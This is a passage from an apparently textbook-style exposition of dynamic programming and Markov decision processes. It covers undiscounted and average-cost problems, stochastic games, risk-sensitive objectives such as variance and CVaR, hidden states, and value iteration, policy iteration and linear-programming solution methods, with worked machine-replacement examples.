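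Another member of the family shows that acting greedily on the correct cost-to-go can still produce a bad policy. Suppose waiting is free and demolition earns 1 from the scrap, so b = −1. The optimal cost-to-go is −1, and the owner achieves it by demolishing the shed at any time. Under the greedy rule, demolishing today gives −1 and waiting gives 0 plus −1, so the two options tie. An owner who breaks the tie in favour of waiting will do so every week and never collect the scrap. With discounting, waiting would give only −γ, and the tie would disappear.

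J* may also fail to satisfy the equation. In an example that Bertsekas takes from work with Huizhen Yu, a coin toss sends the process into one of two loops. In one loop the costs 1, −2 and 1 repeat, so the running total cycles through 1, −1 and 0. In the other loop every sign is reversed. Neither total converges, so Bertsekas follows a common convention and uses the highest value to which the total keeps returning, which is 1 in both loops. Before the toss, the two loops cancel in expectation, so the expected running total is 0 at every stage and the cost-to-go is 0. But the equation would give 1, because the toss is free and the cost-to-go after it is 1 whichever way the coin lands.

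### Conditions that restore uniqueness

Many problems have no natural discount factor. A driver who wants the quickest route home counts later minutes as much as earlier ones. In these *stochastic shortest-path problems*, the decision maker wants to reach a destination, where costs stop, at the least expected total cost.

A discount factor close to 1 is not a safe substitute. Suppose waiting costs 0.01 a stage and leaving costs 1. Without discounting, the optimal policy is to leave at once. With γ = 0.95, waiting forever costs only 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the optimal policy is never to leave. Only a discount factor above 0.99 gives the right answer here, and the threshold would differ for another problem. Bertsekas warns of the same effect in road networks, where a discounted traveller may circle a short loop to put off an unavoidable high-cost stretch.

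Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, found conditions under which the undiscounted equation works almost as well as the discounted one. They call a stationary policy *proper* if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every state, and *improper* otherwise. With finitely many states and actions, the conditions are that at least one proper policy exists and every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one starting state. Individual costs may be positive or negative.

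Under these conditions, J* is the only solution with a cost of 0 at the destination, and applying T repeatedly converges to J* from any starting guess. A stationary policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy for J*. The shed violates the second condition, because never demolishing it is an improper policy with a finite cost. In a road network without chance, the conditions mean that every place has a route to the destination and that every closed loop has positive length, since even one loop of length zero allows false solutions.

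These results hold even when T is not a contraction. For example, if waiting costs 1 and leaving costs 2, T turns a guess J into min(1 + J, 2). The guesses 0 and 0.5 become 1 and 1.5, which are no closer together, although both reach 2 at the next step. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis used monotonicity to trap any starting guess between a lower one that rises to J* under repeated application of T and a higher one that falls to it. This argument does not guarantee a rate of convergence. If every stationary policy is proper, T is a contraction when differences are measured with a suitable weight for each state. QuantEcon's textbook *Abstract Decision Processes* goes further and bases its whole theory on order, meaning which guesses lie above others, instead of on distance.

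A second set of conditions is that costs are never negative and some optimal policy is proper. J* is then the only nonnegative solution. Solutions with negative values have to be excluded because J = −7 would still satisfy the equation if demolishing the shed were free.

The number of actions matters too. Suppose that at each stage the decision maker chooses any probability u above 0 of leaving, and earns u for that stage. Under every stationary policy, the decision maker eventually leaves and earns 1 in total on average, so the optimal cost J* is −1. But every number below −1 also satisfies the equation, because u can be so small that choosing it is almost the same as staying and earning nothing. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis rule this out by requiring the set of actions to be closed and bounded, with costs and probabilities that vary suitably with the action.

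Eaton and Zadeh first posed the problem in 1962, for a pursuer trying to intercept a randomly moving target. Later authors called it the first passage problem and transient programming, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added a fourth name, the stochastic shortest path problem. Discounted problems are a special case. If the discount factor is the probability that the factory stays open for another period, closure is the destination, and every policy reaches it with probability 1.

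### Minimising the cost per stage

If the process never ends and there is no discounting, the total cost is usually infinite for every policy. The decision maker can still compare policies by their average cost per stage. An owner who replaces every worn machine has a good one for two stages on average and then pays 5 at the next stage, so the average cost is 5/3, or about 1.667, per stage. An owner who never replaces the machine eventually pays 2 at every stage, so the average is 2.

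The equation for this criterion follows from the finite-horizon recursion. Over a long horizon of n stages, the optimal cost should be about nλ + h(s), where λ is the least average cost per stage and h(s) allows for a good or bad starting state. Putting this into the recursion with γ = 1 and cancelling (n − 1)λ from both sides gives

λ + h(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′)].

The unknowns are now the number λ and the function h, which many authors call the *bias*. The equation still holds if a constant is added to h, so we can set h(good) = 0. The equation for the good state then gives h(worn) = 2λ. Assuming it is better to replace a worn machine, the equation for the worn state gives λ + 2λ = 5, so λ = 1.667 and h(worn) = 3.333. Running the worn machine instead would make the right-hand side 2 + 3.333 = 5.333, which is more than the 5 for replacement, so replacement is the better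 choice.

A single λ for all states makes sense if the starting state has no lasting effect, for instance when some policy leads from any state to any other. If the process can get trapped in separate groups of states with different average costs, λ has to depend on the state. Temporary waste doesn't change the long-run average, so an owner who wastes money for ten years and then acts optimally has the same average as one who acts optimally from the start. Acting greedily on h avoids such waste in the machine problem.

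Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) treats the case without discounting as the limit of discounted problems. At γ = 0.99, the machine's cost-to-go is 165.55 if it is good and 168.90 if it is worn. Multiplying these values by 1 − γ gives 1.656 and 1.689, on either side of the average cost per stage, 1.667. The two costs-to-go differ by 3.344, close to the bias of 3.333.

The equation may not determine the bias h even up to a constant. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives an example with two states, x and y, in which staying put is free and switching costs 1. The least average cost is 0 and the two states are equally good, but any h satisfies the equation if h(x) and h(y) differ by at most 1. If staying in x costs 0.1 a stage instead, h(x) must exceed h(y) by exactly 1, the cost of moving to y. *Generic uniqueness of the bias vector of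 finite zero-sum stochastic games* (Akian, Gaubert and Hochart, 2016) studies the same equation for two-player games, written as T(h) = λ + h, and proves that h is unique up to a constant for almost all choices of the payments.

### Two players with opposite aims

So far, only chance has been outside the decision maker's control. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, the paper Bellman cited on games, adds a second player with the opposite aim. In each state, the players choose their moves at the same time, and these moves determine both the probabilities of the next state and how much the first player pays the second. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general model of a dynamic game.

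A single stage is a matrix game: the rows are the first player's moves, the columns are the second's, and each entry is a payment. Either player may need to choose at random, since an opponent can exploit a predictable move. The *value* of the matrix, written val, is the expected payment when both players randomise as well as they can. Let a(i,j) be the payment in state s for moves i and j, and let P(s′|s,i,j) be the probability that play continues in state s′. Shapley's equation is

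v(s) = val of the matrix with entries a(i,j) + Σ P(s′|s,i,j) v(s′).

In Shapley's equation, the value of a matrix game replaces Bellman's minimum over actions. The equation doesn't need a discount factor. Shapley assumed that the game has some probability of ending after every pair of moves, so the probabilities of continuing add up to less than 1.

For example, a guard watches one of two doors each night and a thief tries one of them. If they choose the same door, the guard catches the thief and the game ends. Otherwise the thief takes 6 from behind the front door or 1 from behind the back door, and returns the next night with probability 0.5. If v is the expected total loss, tonight's matrix is

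| | Thief tries front | Thief tries back |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at front | 0 | 1 + 0.5v |
| Guard at back | 6 + 0.5v | 0 |

The guard should choose the probabilities that make both doors equally attractive to the thief. This gives a value of (1 + 0.5v)(6 + 0.5v)/(7 + v), and setting it equal to v gives v = 4/3. The guard watches the front door with probability 0.8, compared with 6/7, or about 0.86, if the thief could come only once. The back door needs more attention in the longer game because a thief who escapes with 1 may come back for 6.

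The contraction proof needs one new fact. If the corresponding entries of two matrices differ by at most d, so do the values of the matrices. The first player can keep the strategy that is best for one matrix and pay at most d more in the other, and the second player can make the matching argument. Kalogiannis (2021) gives the remaining steps in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*. Changing the guess for v changes the entries only through the continuation terms. If s is the smallest probability of stopping, those terms change by at most 1 − s times the largest change in the guess. So 1 − s takes the place of γ, and v exists and is unique. Both players also have stationary optimal strategies, though unlike the owner of the machine, they may have to choose actions at random. They find these strategies by solving the matrix game in each state with the correct v in the entries.

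If the second player has only one move in every state, Shapley's equation becomes Bellman's, with the chance of stopping in place of discounting. Shapley's proof, published in 1953, therefore covered the discounted problem for one decision maker twelve years before Blackwell's paper.

As with one-player problems, games that never stop are much harder. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved that such games still have a value when there are finitely many states and moves. But stationary strategies may no longer be enough to come close to that value, so a player may have to consider the game's history.

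## When the recursion gives the right answer and when it does not

The induction proof for finite horizons relied on three properties of the problem. First, the state contains everything in the past that affects later costs and transitions. Second, the problem has *separability*: the total cost from any stage onward depends only on the cost of that stage and a single number for the later stages, so the total can be built up from the last stage to the first. Third, lowering the cost of the later stages never raises the total, which is the monotonicity that the operator T had in the infinite-horizon case. If one of these properties is missing, the recursion still fills in the table, but the numbers may be wrong and nothing in the table shows it.

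### Totals that are not sums

A sum of costs is separable and monotone, and so are some other totals. Suppose a lorry driver wants the route whose steepest climb is as gentle as possible, and chance plays no part. The total is then the largest of the stage costs, and the recursion becomes

Jₙ(s) = min over a of max(c(s,a), Jₙ₋₁(s′)).

*Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes* (Mitten, 1964) shows that one can efficiently build an optimal process from optimal subprocesses if the function that combines their returns satisfies certain restrictions.

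An objective can lose its separability when outcomes are random. Suppose the first climb is 5%, and the driver then chooses between a road with a 5% climb and one with an equal chance of a 0% or 10% climb. Both roads have an expected climb of 5%. But the expected steepest climb of the whole journey is 5% with the first road and 7.5% with the second, so it can't be calculated from the first climb and the expected climb on the later road alone.

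A total can also be separable without being monotone. Suppose the total is the product of two numbers, and the decision maker wants to minimize it. He chooses −1 or 1 at the first stage and 2 or 5 at the second. The recursion picks 2 at the second stage, because 2 is less than 5, and then −1 at the first, which gives −2. The lowest possible product is −5, from −1 and 5. To find it, the recursion would have to carry back the greatest value of the second number as well as the least.

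Furukawa and Iwamoto (1976), in *Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems*, proved that separability and monotonicity are enough for the recursion to give the right answer when the best values are attained. Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the remaining decisions of an optimal policy are optimal for the remaining problem, needs a stronger condition. Suppose a driver wants to minimize the steepest climb on his route, and every route starts with a 10% climb. If he later takes a road with a 7% climb when he could have taken one with 3%, his route is still optimal because its steepest climb is 10% either way, but his remaining decisions are not optimal for the remaining journey. Furukawa and Iwamoto rule this out by requiring strict monotonicity, under which a better continuation always improves the total. Morin (1982), in *Monotonicity and the principle of optimality*,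 treated the relation between the two for finite dynamic programs.

Porteus (1975), in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality*, concluded that people should in practice rely on the optimality equations rather than the principle. Sniedovich (1986), in *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality*, defended Bellman, arguing that later authors had misconstrued the principle because they overlooked special features of the model for which Bellman stated it. In Bellman's first model, only the final state matters, so a better continuation always improves the total.

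Other problems fit this form if the state records whatever the total depends on. For the lorry driver, this is the steepest climb so far. Once he has climbed a 10% gradient, the roads with 3% and 7% both lead to a final figure of 10%, so both are optimal and the principle holds again. Adding such information to the state is the standard fix, but it makes the table larger. The complete history is always a sufficient state, but in the earlier problem with 10 states, 3 actions and 12 stages, there are about 1.8 × 10^17 possible histories by the last decision.

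### Preferences that change with the date

Sometimes the decision maker's preferences break monotonicity. Suppose a person has to do a task once, at a cost of 7 at stage 0, 10 at stage 1 or 15 at stage 2. He counts present costs in full and halves future costs, however distant, which economists call *present bias*. At stage 0, he prefers to do the task at stage 1, which counts as 5, compared with 7 for doing it at once and 7.5 for waiting until stage 2. At stage 1, however, the 10 counts in full and the 15 still counts as 7.5, so he puts the task off again.

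The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of conflict in 1955. The outcome depends on what the person foresees and whether he can bind himself:

| Person | What he does | Cost he pays |
|---|---|---|
| naive | expects to act at stage 1, but delays again | 15 |
| committed | binds himself at stage 0 to act at stage 1 | 10 |
| sophisticated | foresees the delay and acts at stage 0 | 7 |

The sophisticated person cannot bind himself. He knows that if he waits he will later pay 15, which counts as 7.5 today, so he pays 7 now. He pays the least of the three, but the committed plan is still the best when judged at stage 0, where it counts as 5.

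Backward induction gives the committed plan if every stage uses the weights of stage 0. If each stage uses its own weights, it gives the sophisticated solution. In that case, the calculation has to carry back the 15 that the person will actually incur, not the 7.5 that he minimises at stage 1. To predict the naive person's behaviour, we recompute the committed plan at every stage and carry out only its first action.

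Putting γ = 0.5 into Bellman's equation solves a different problem, because it quarters a cost two stages away. Someone who discounts this way would plan from the start to act at stage 2 and would never change his mind. A constant discount factor avoids the conflict because moving from stage 1 back to stage 0 multiplies both later costs by the same γ, which leaves their order unchanged.

With an infinite horizon, there may be several sophisticated solutions. Suppose the task always costs 10, and each stage of delay immediately costs 3. Waiting counts as 3 + 5 = 8 if the person expects to act at the next stage, 9.5 if in two stages, and 11 if in three. Since acting now costs 10, he accepts a delay of two stages but not of three. Acting at stages 0, 3, 6 and so on (if the task is still undone) is therefore a consistent rule, but so is acting at stages 1, 4, 7 and so on, or at stages 2, 5, 8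 and so on. Adding information to the state does not determine which rule he follows, because he already knows everything relevant.

### Variance and the running total

An owner who dislikes risk might want to minimise the mean of the total cost plus its variance. Suppose the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and at the second stage he can pay nothing or throw away 10. If he considers the second stage alone, he will never throw money away. The total is then 0 or 10, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so the objective is 30. If he instead throws away 10 whenever the first stage costs nothing, the total is always 10, the variance is 0, and the objective is 10.

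Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) point out the same effect in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. A decision maker who has been unexpectedly lucky may try to lose money to keep the variance small. This counts against variance as a measure of risk at least as much as it counts against the recursion.

A policy can behave this way only if the state includes the total so far. The variance also depends on the mean of the whole policy, which nobody knows until the policy is complete. One way round this is to use the fact that the variance equals the expected squared distance between the total and a fixed number m, minimised over m. For a given m, the expected squared distance is an ordinary expected cost that depends on the final total, so the recursion can minimise it together with the mean. The owner then searches over m. With m = 5 he gets the policy that costs 30, and with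 m = 10 the one that costs 10.

If all costs are whole numbers between −K and K, the running total over T stages has at most 2KT + 1 possible values. With T = 12 and K = 1,000, including the total in the state multiplies the number of states by up to 24,001. If the costs are arbitrary numbers, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with T.

Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable, because Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether any policy achieves a given mean and variance is NP-hard. No algorithm can always decide this in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from a problem known to be hard, dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, and turns it into a decision process. With probability one half, the process stops at once with a total of 0. Otherwise it passes through one state for each number, where the decision maker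 either gains or loses that number. The variance can be zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, which is possible for 3, 5 and 8 but not for 3, 5 and 7.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem remains hard for policies that ignore the running total and depend only on the original state and the stage, even when every gain or loss is 0 or 1.

### Which risk objectives need no larger state

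Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determined which objectives a recursion can optimise exactly without the running total. They considered finite horizons without discounting, and objectives that vary continuously with the probability distribution of the total. Apart from the expected value, the only possibilities are the exponential objectives

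(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total cost)]

and others that rank policies in the same way. For costs, a positive λ expresses aversion to risk. Carrying back the whole distribution of the later costs, instead of one number, does not add any others.

Marthe and colleagues derived this from two requirements. The order of two continuations must not reverse when the same past cost is added to both, or when each is mixed with the same third prospect. Mean plus variance violates the second requirement. Throwing away 10 is the worse choice on its own, but the better one when there is an even chance that the total cost will be 10 anyway.

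The exponential objective works because the exponential of a sum is a product. Its recursion is

Jₙ(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + (1/λ) log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(λ Jₙ₋₁(s′))].

With λ = 0.1, an even chance of paying 0 or 10 is equivalent to paying about 6.20 for certain, compared with a mean of 5. If the owner has already paid 7, the figure becomes 13.20, so the past adds a constant and does not affect his choice. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) gives the corresponding result for a trader with this objective, whose later trades do not change after an early loss. People who find this indifference to past losses unreasonable need a different objective and a larger state. With discounting, the risk aversion in the recursion has to change from stage to stage, and the optimal policy is no longer stationary.

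Adding the running total to the state allows many more objectives. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a recursion on whole distributions. With a finite horizon and no discounting, the method can optimise the expected value of any function of the total. With an infinite horizon, a greedy policy can still fail. Suppose a decision maker can either take 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing, and wants to maximise the probability that his discounted total is above 0. Waiting one more stage never lowers this probability, provided that he stops eventually, so a greedy policy may wait forever and end with nothing.

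### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Banks and regulators often use *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst half or the worst 5%. In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott found a way to optimise it with the running total, which *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes. When the decision maker maximises gains, the CVaR at level α is the largest value, over all thresholds z, of

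z − (expected shortfall below z)/α.

For a fixed z, the shortfall depends only on the final total, so an ordinary recursion can minimise its expected value. A search then finds the best z. But the state must include the running total, which may be any real number, so even a problem with two states ends up with infinitely many.

Many researchers preferred another recursion, published in 2015, that adds the current risk level to the state instead. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to divide into a grid. But Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this recursion can give the wrong answer however fine the grid.

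Their counterexample has only one decision. With probability one half, the decision maker gains 10. Otherwise he can take nothing, or accept a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6. He wants to maximize the average over the worst half of outcomes. If he declines the gamble, the worst half consists of zeros, so the average is 0. If he accepts it, the worst half consists of the loss of 50, with probability 0.2, and gains of 10, with probability 0.3, so the average is −14. The best achievable average is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

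The error comes from the order of two choices. The CVaR of the worst half equals the mean under the most pessimistic probabilities that at most double the original probability of any outcome. For a fixed policy, these probabilities can be found stage by stage. When the recursion also optimises the policy, it picks the best action separately for each set of pessimistic probabilities, as if the decision maker could see them before acting, but a real policy has to be chosen first. Hau and colleagues proved that a similar recursion does work for value at risk, which is a cut-off between the worst outcomes and the rest, not an average.

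Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found a limit that no algorithm of this type can remove. In their example, no single policy based on the state and current risk level is optimal for every starting risk level. They recommend computing a separate policy for each starting level of interest.

One can also make the recursion correct by changing the objective to one that applies the risk measure at every stage to the next stage's cost-to-go. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) explains that, under standard conditions, every *time-consistent* measure has this nested form. Time consistency is again a monotonicity condition. If two plans cost the same now and one is no riskier than the other from the next stage on, that plan must also be no riskier today.

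The nested objective can be far more cautious than the original. Suppose two coin tosses each cost 0 or 10. The original objective, the average of the worst half of the totals, is 15. The nested calculation counts the second toss as 10 and then adds the average of the worst half of the first, which gives 20, the worst possible total. With ten tosses it gives 100, the total when all ten go badly, which happens less than once in a thousand times. A decision maker who cares about the total should not adopt the nested objective just because it is easier to compute.

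### States that the decision maker cannot see

Suppose now that the owner cannot tell a worn machine from a good one, and that the extra running cost appears only on a later bill. Each week he inspects one part. A good machine makes a defective part with probability 0.1, and a worn machine with probability 0.4. The latest inspection alone cannot replace the true state in the recursion, because earlier inspections also provide evidence of wear.

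He can instead use his *belief*, which here is the probability b that the machine is worn, given everything he has observed. It changes in two steps. A week of running raises b to b + 0.5(1 − b), because a good machine becomes worn with probability 0.5. The owner then applies Bayes' rule to the part he inspects. If he starts with a machine that is certainly good, b is 0.5 after a week. A defective part raises it to

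(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8,

while a sound part lowers it to 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. After a defective part, another week raises b from 0.8 to 0.9, and a second defective part raises it to about 0.973. A recursion that used only the latest inspection would treat 0.8 and 0.973 as the same state.

The next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the next inspection, so beliefs are the states of an ordinary Markov decision process. If o is the result of the inspection and b′ the belief that follows, the optimality equation is

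J*(b) = min over a of [c(b,a) + γ Σ P(o|b,a) J*(b′)],

where running costs 2b on average and replacing costs 5. The owner must now be allowed to replace a good machine, since he may do so by mistake. The inspector in Wald's sequential analysis faces a problem of the same kind.

The equation also gives the value of information. If a mechanic could tell the owner for certain whether the machine is worn, the most he should pay is

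J*(b) − [(1 − b) J*(0) + b J*(1)].

This is the cost-to-go without the mechanic's report minus its expected value with it.

Using beliefs as states again makes the set of states larger. If there are two hidden states, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, whereas two visible states would give only two possibilities. With 10 hidden states, a belief consists of 10 probabilities that add up to 1, and rounding them to whole percentages still leaves about 4 × 10^12 different beliefs. Researchers think that no efficient exact method exists for hidden-state problems in general.

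## Three ways to compute the cost-to-go

When the decision maker can observe the state and there are finitely many states and actions, three standard methods find J*. Value iteration improves a guess at the costs-to-go, and policy iteration improves a policy. The third method turns the optimality equation into a linear program, which general-purpose software can solve. Ye's *MS&E310 Lecture Note #10* traces value iteration to Shapley in 1953 and Bellman in 1957, policy iteration to Howard in 1960, and the linear program to de Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne, also in 1960.

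### Value iteration

Value iteration applies the Bellman operator T until the figures almost stop changing:

1. Start with any guess J, such as 0 in every state.
2. In every state, compute c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) J(s′) for each action and keep the smallest result. This gives TJ.
3. If any figure changed by more than ε(1 − γ)/γ, put TJ in place of J and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop. TJ is then within ε of J* in every state.

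A *sweep* is one pass through all the states. Like one stage of backward induction, it takes at most states² × actions multiplications. It takes fewer if each action leads to only a few next states.

The stopping rule follows from the contraction property. If a sweep changes no figure by more than δ, all later sweeps together can move a figure by at most γδ/(1 − γ). For the machine, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the owner can stop when the largest change is at most 0.0011. Starting from 0, this happens at sweep 72, the same number that the contraction bound gave in advance using the value of J*, which the owner does not know at the start. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a bound that needs only the size of the first change. Here the first sweep changes a figure by 2, and the bound is 77 sweeps.

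| Sweeps | Figure for good | Figure for worn | Largest change in last sweep | Range that must contain J*(worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.621 | 8.052 | 1.230 | 18.615 to 19.123 |
| 7 | 6.688 | 10.132 | 0.985 | 18.894 to 18.997 |
| 10 | 9.080 | 12.528 | 0.716 | 18.963 to 18.972 |
| 72 | 15.508 | 18.956 | 0.001 | 18.966 |

The owner wants a good policy as well as accurate figures. If every figure is within ε of J*, the estimated later costs can be up to γε too low for a bad action and up to γε too high for the best one. The greedy policy can therefore lose up to 2γε at every stage, or 2γε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the total is 0.18, which is 18 times the error bound for the figures.

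The policy is often right well before the cost estimates are. In the machine example, replacing a worn machine is the minimising action from the fifth sweep on, although the estimates for both states are still about 10.9 too low after that sweep. The two errors are nearly equal, and an error that is the same in every state does not affect the choice of action.

This also leads to a much better stopping rule. Suppose a sweep raises every figure by at least m and at most M. T is monotone and shrinks an added constant by the factor γ, so the next sweep raises every figure by at least γm and at most γM. Summing the increases over all later sweeps shows that J* lies between TJ + γm/(1 − γ) and TJ + γM/(1 − γ). The last column of the table gives these ranges for a worn machine.

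After seven sweeps, J*(worn) is at least 18.894 and J*(good) is at most 15.553, so running a worn machine costs at least 2 + 0.9 × 18.894 = 19.005 and replacing it costs at most 5 + 0.9 × 15.553 = 18.998. These bounds prove that replacement is optimal. After ten sweeps, the midpoints of the ranges are within 0.01 of J*. The first rule took 72 sweeps to get that close.

Value iteration slows down as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the contraction bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.01 only after 969 sweeps.

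### Policy iteration

Policy iteration alternates between finding the exact cost of a policy and improving it:

1. Start with any policy π.
2. Evaluate π by solving the equations Jπ(s) = c(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) Jπ(s′). There is one equation and one unknown for each state, and the equations are linear because the policy has already fixed the actions.
3. Improve π. In every state, find the action that minimises c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Jπ(s′), and keep the present action if it ties for the minimum.
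4. If no action changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new policy.

Suppose the owner of the machine starts with a policy of never replacing it. The evaluation gives a cost-to-go of 16.364 for a good machine and 20 for a worn one. Replacing a worn machine would cost 5 + 0.9 × 16.364 = 19.727, which is less than 20, so the owner switches to replacing worn machines. The second evaluation gives 15.517 and 18.966. Running a worn machine would now cost 19.069, which is more than 18.966, so the policy stays the same and the method stops.

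The improved policy μ is never worse than the original policy π. Following μ for one stage and π afterward costs at most Jπ from any state, because μ takes the best first action and π's own action was among the candidates. Following μ for two stages and then π costs no more than that, because the first action is the same and the cost after it is the same or lower. The same argument applies to each extra stage of μ. In the limit the decision maker follows μ forever, so Jμ ≤ Jπ in every state. If μ's action has a strictly lower cost in some state, the first of these plans already costs less than Jπ there, and the later plans cost no more than the first, so Jμ < Jπ in that state.

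The method therefore never returns to a policy it has replaced, and because there are finitely many policies, it must stop. When it does, no action beats the policy's own in any state, so Jπ satisfies the optimality equation. J* is the only solution to that equation, so Jπ = J*. The rule about ties prevents the method from alternating forever between two equally good policies, which it could otherwise do.

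The proof also shows that a round of policy iteration makes at least as much progress as a sweep of value iteration, because the first plan, μ for one stage and then π, has cost TJπ, and Jμ is no higher. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) uses this fact to extend a bound on running time from value iteration to policy iteration. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the worst-case number of rounds can still grow exponentially with the number of states if γ may approach 1, even when transitions are deterministic.

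Bellman had part of this idea in his 1953 address. He distinguished approximation in function space, which is value iteration, from approximation in policy space, and thought the second simpler and more natural. He had already written about the second as "approximation in strategy space" in *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1953). In the address, one guesses a policy, computes its return, and then applies the operator repeatedly. The computed return improves or stays the same at every step.

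Starting from "never replace", Bellman's version estimates the cost-to-go of a worn machine as 20, 19.727, 19.727, 19.617 and so on, converging to 18.966. Howard's method reaches 18.966 in one step because it evaluates each new policy afresh. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same contrast in an engine replacement problem with two states and γ = 0.9. Policy iteration came within 8 × 10⁻¹² of the answer after two improvements. Value iteration from the same start first produced thirteen pairs of figures that are not the value of any policy.

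These large steps take a lot of computation. Solving the equations by elimination takes on the order of states³ operations, and the improvement takes another states² × actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is about a billion operations to solve the equations and 10 million for the improvement.

### The linear program

The optimality equation is not linear because it contains a minimum. But saying that J(s) is at most the smallest of several quantities is the same as saying that it is at most each of them, and each of these conditions is linear. The linear program is therefore:

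maximise Σ J(s), subject to J(s) ≤ c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) J(s′) for every state s and action a.

We maximise the sum, even though the aim is to minimise costs, because J* is the largest J that meets the constraints J ≤ TJ. Since T is monotone, applying it repeatedly to both sides of J ≤ TJ gives J ≤ TJ ≤ T²J ≤ …, and this rising sequence converges to J*. So every J that meets the constraints is at most J* in every state. J* meets them too, and any other J that does is lower in at least one state and therefore has a smaller sum.

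The machine's program has two unknowns and three constraints, one for each row of the original table of actions:

J(good) ≤ 0.45 J(good) + 0.45 J(worn)

J(worn) ≤ 2 + 0.9 J(worn)

J(worn) ≤ 5 + 0.9 J(good)

The second constraint simplifies to J(worn) ≤ 20. The first and third hold with equality at (15.517, 18.966), the only corner of the feasible region. The second holds strictly there, because 18.966 is less than 20. An action is optimal exactly when its constraint holds with equality at the solution, so the owner can find the optimal policy by checking which constraints do.

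The sum may give the states any positive weights, but a weight of zero can lead to a suboptimal policy. Someone who always starts in the same state might maximise J for that state alone. The program then finds the right cost for the starting state, but it may set the cost of another state too low, so that moving there looks better than it is. Grand-Clément gives an example, with rewards instead of costs, in which this creates a tie between two actions, and choosing the wrong one yields a return of 1/4 when 1/2 was possible.

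The work per step and the stopping rule depend on which method the software uses. The *simplex method*, which Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from one corner to a neighbouring one and stops when no neighbour is better. In its textbook form, each move takes work of the order of states² × actions, about the same as a sweep. Interior-point methods move through the middle of the region and stop when a bound on the remaining error is small enough. They take fewer steps, but each step requires solving a system of linear equations.

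### Policy iteration as a simplex method

Every linear program has a second form, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual's unknowns are x(s,a), the expected discounted number of times that the decision maker takes action a in state s. The dual minimises Σ c(s,a) x(s,a). For each state, one constraint requires the discounted visits to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals.

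Suppose one machine starts good and another starts worn. If the owner never replaces a worn machine, the two together make 18.18 discounted runs in the worn state, which cost 2 × 18.18 = 36.36 in total. Of this, 16.364 comes from the machine that starts good and 20 from the one that starts worn. If the owner always replaces a worn machine, the two need 6.90 discounted replacements, which cost 5 × 6.90 = 34.48 in total, with 15.517 from the machine that starts good and 18.966 from the one that starts worn.

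Each corner of this program corresponds to a policy, because only one action in each state has a positive x there. A simplex step raises one x from zero and lowers another to zero, which changes the action in a single state. In the machine example, the step changes the action in the worn state from "run" to "replace", as policy iteration did.

*Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (2024) describes the correspondence as exact for any version of policy iteration that changes the action in one state at a time. The rules for choosing the next step also carry over. Dantzig's rule, for example, picks the action with the largest immediate improvement, such as the 20 − 19.727 = 0.273 for replacing the machine. *A unified worst case for classical simplex and policy iteration pivot rules* (2023) quotes a theorem that, for undiscounted problems, the two methods take the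 same number of steps when they use the same rule.

Howard's method, which Grand-Clément calls a "block simplex" algorithm, changes the action in every state where it finds an improvement. According to *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, one such round in a problem with N states can, in the worst case, be equivalent to a number of single-state changes (simplex steps) closer to 2^N than to N. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) reports that policy iteration also tends to be faster than linear programming in practice.

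The linear program is still the natural choice when the problem has side conditions. For example, limiting the discounted number of replacements to five adds one linear constraint on x. The best policy may then have to choose at random between running and replacing, and the other two methods would not find such a policy without changes.

### Evaluating a policy approximately

An improvement step rarely needs the exact cost of the current policy. *Modified policy iteration*, which Puterman and Shin published in 1978, replaces the linear equations with a few sweeps that hold the policy fixed. These sweeps don't compare actions, so each takes only states² multiplications. With 1,000 states and 500 actions, an ordinary sweep takes 500 million multiplications and a fixed-policy sweep takes one million, so 50 fixed-policy sweeps add only a tenth to the multiplications in a round. Value iteration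 is the special case with no extra sweeps, and policy iteration is the case with infinitely many (*Decision-Theoretic Planning*, 2011).

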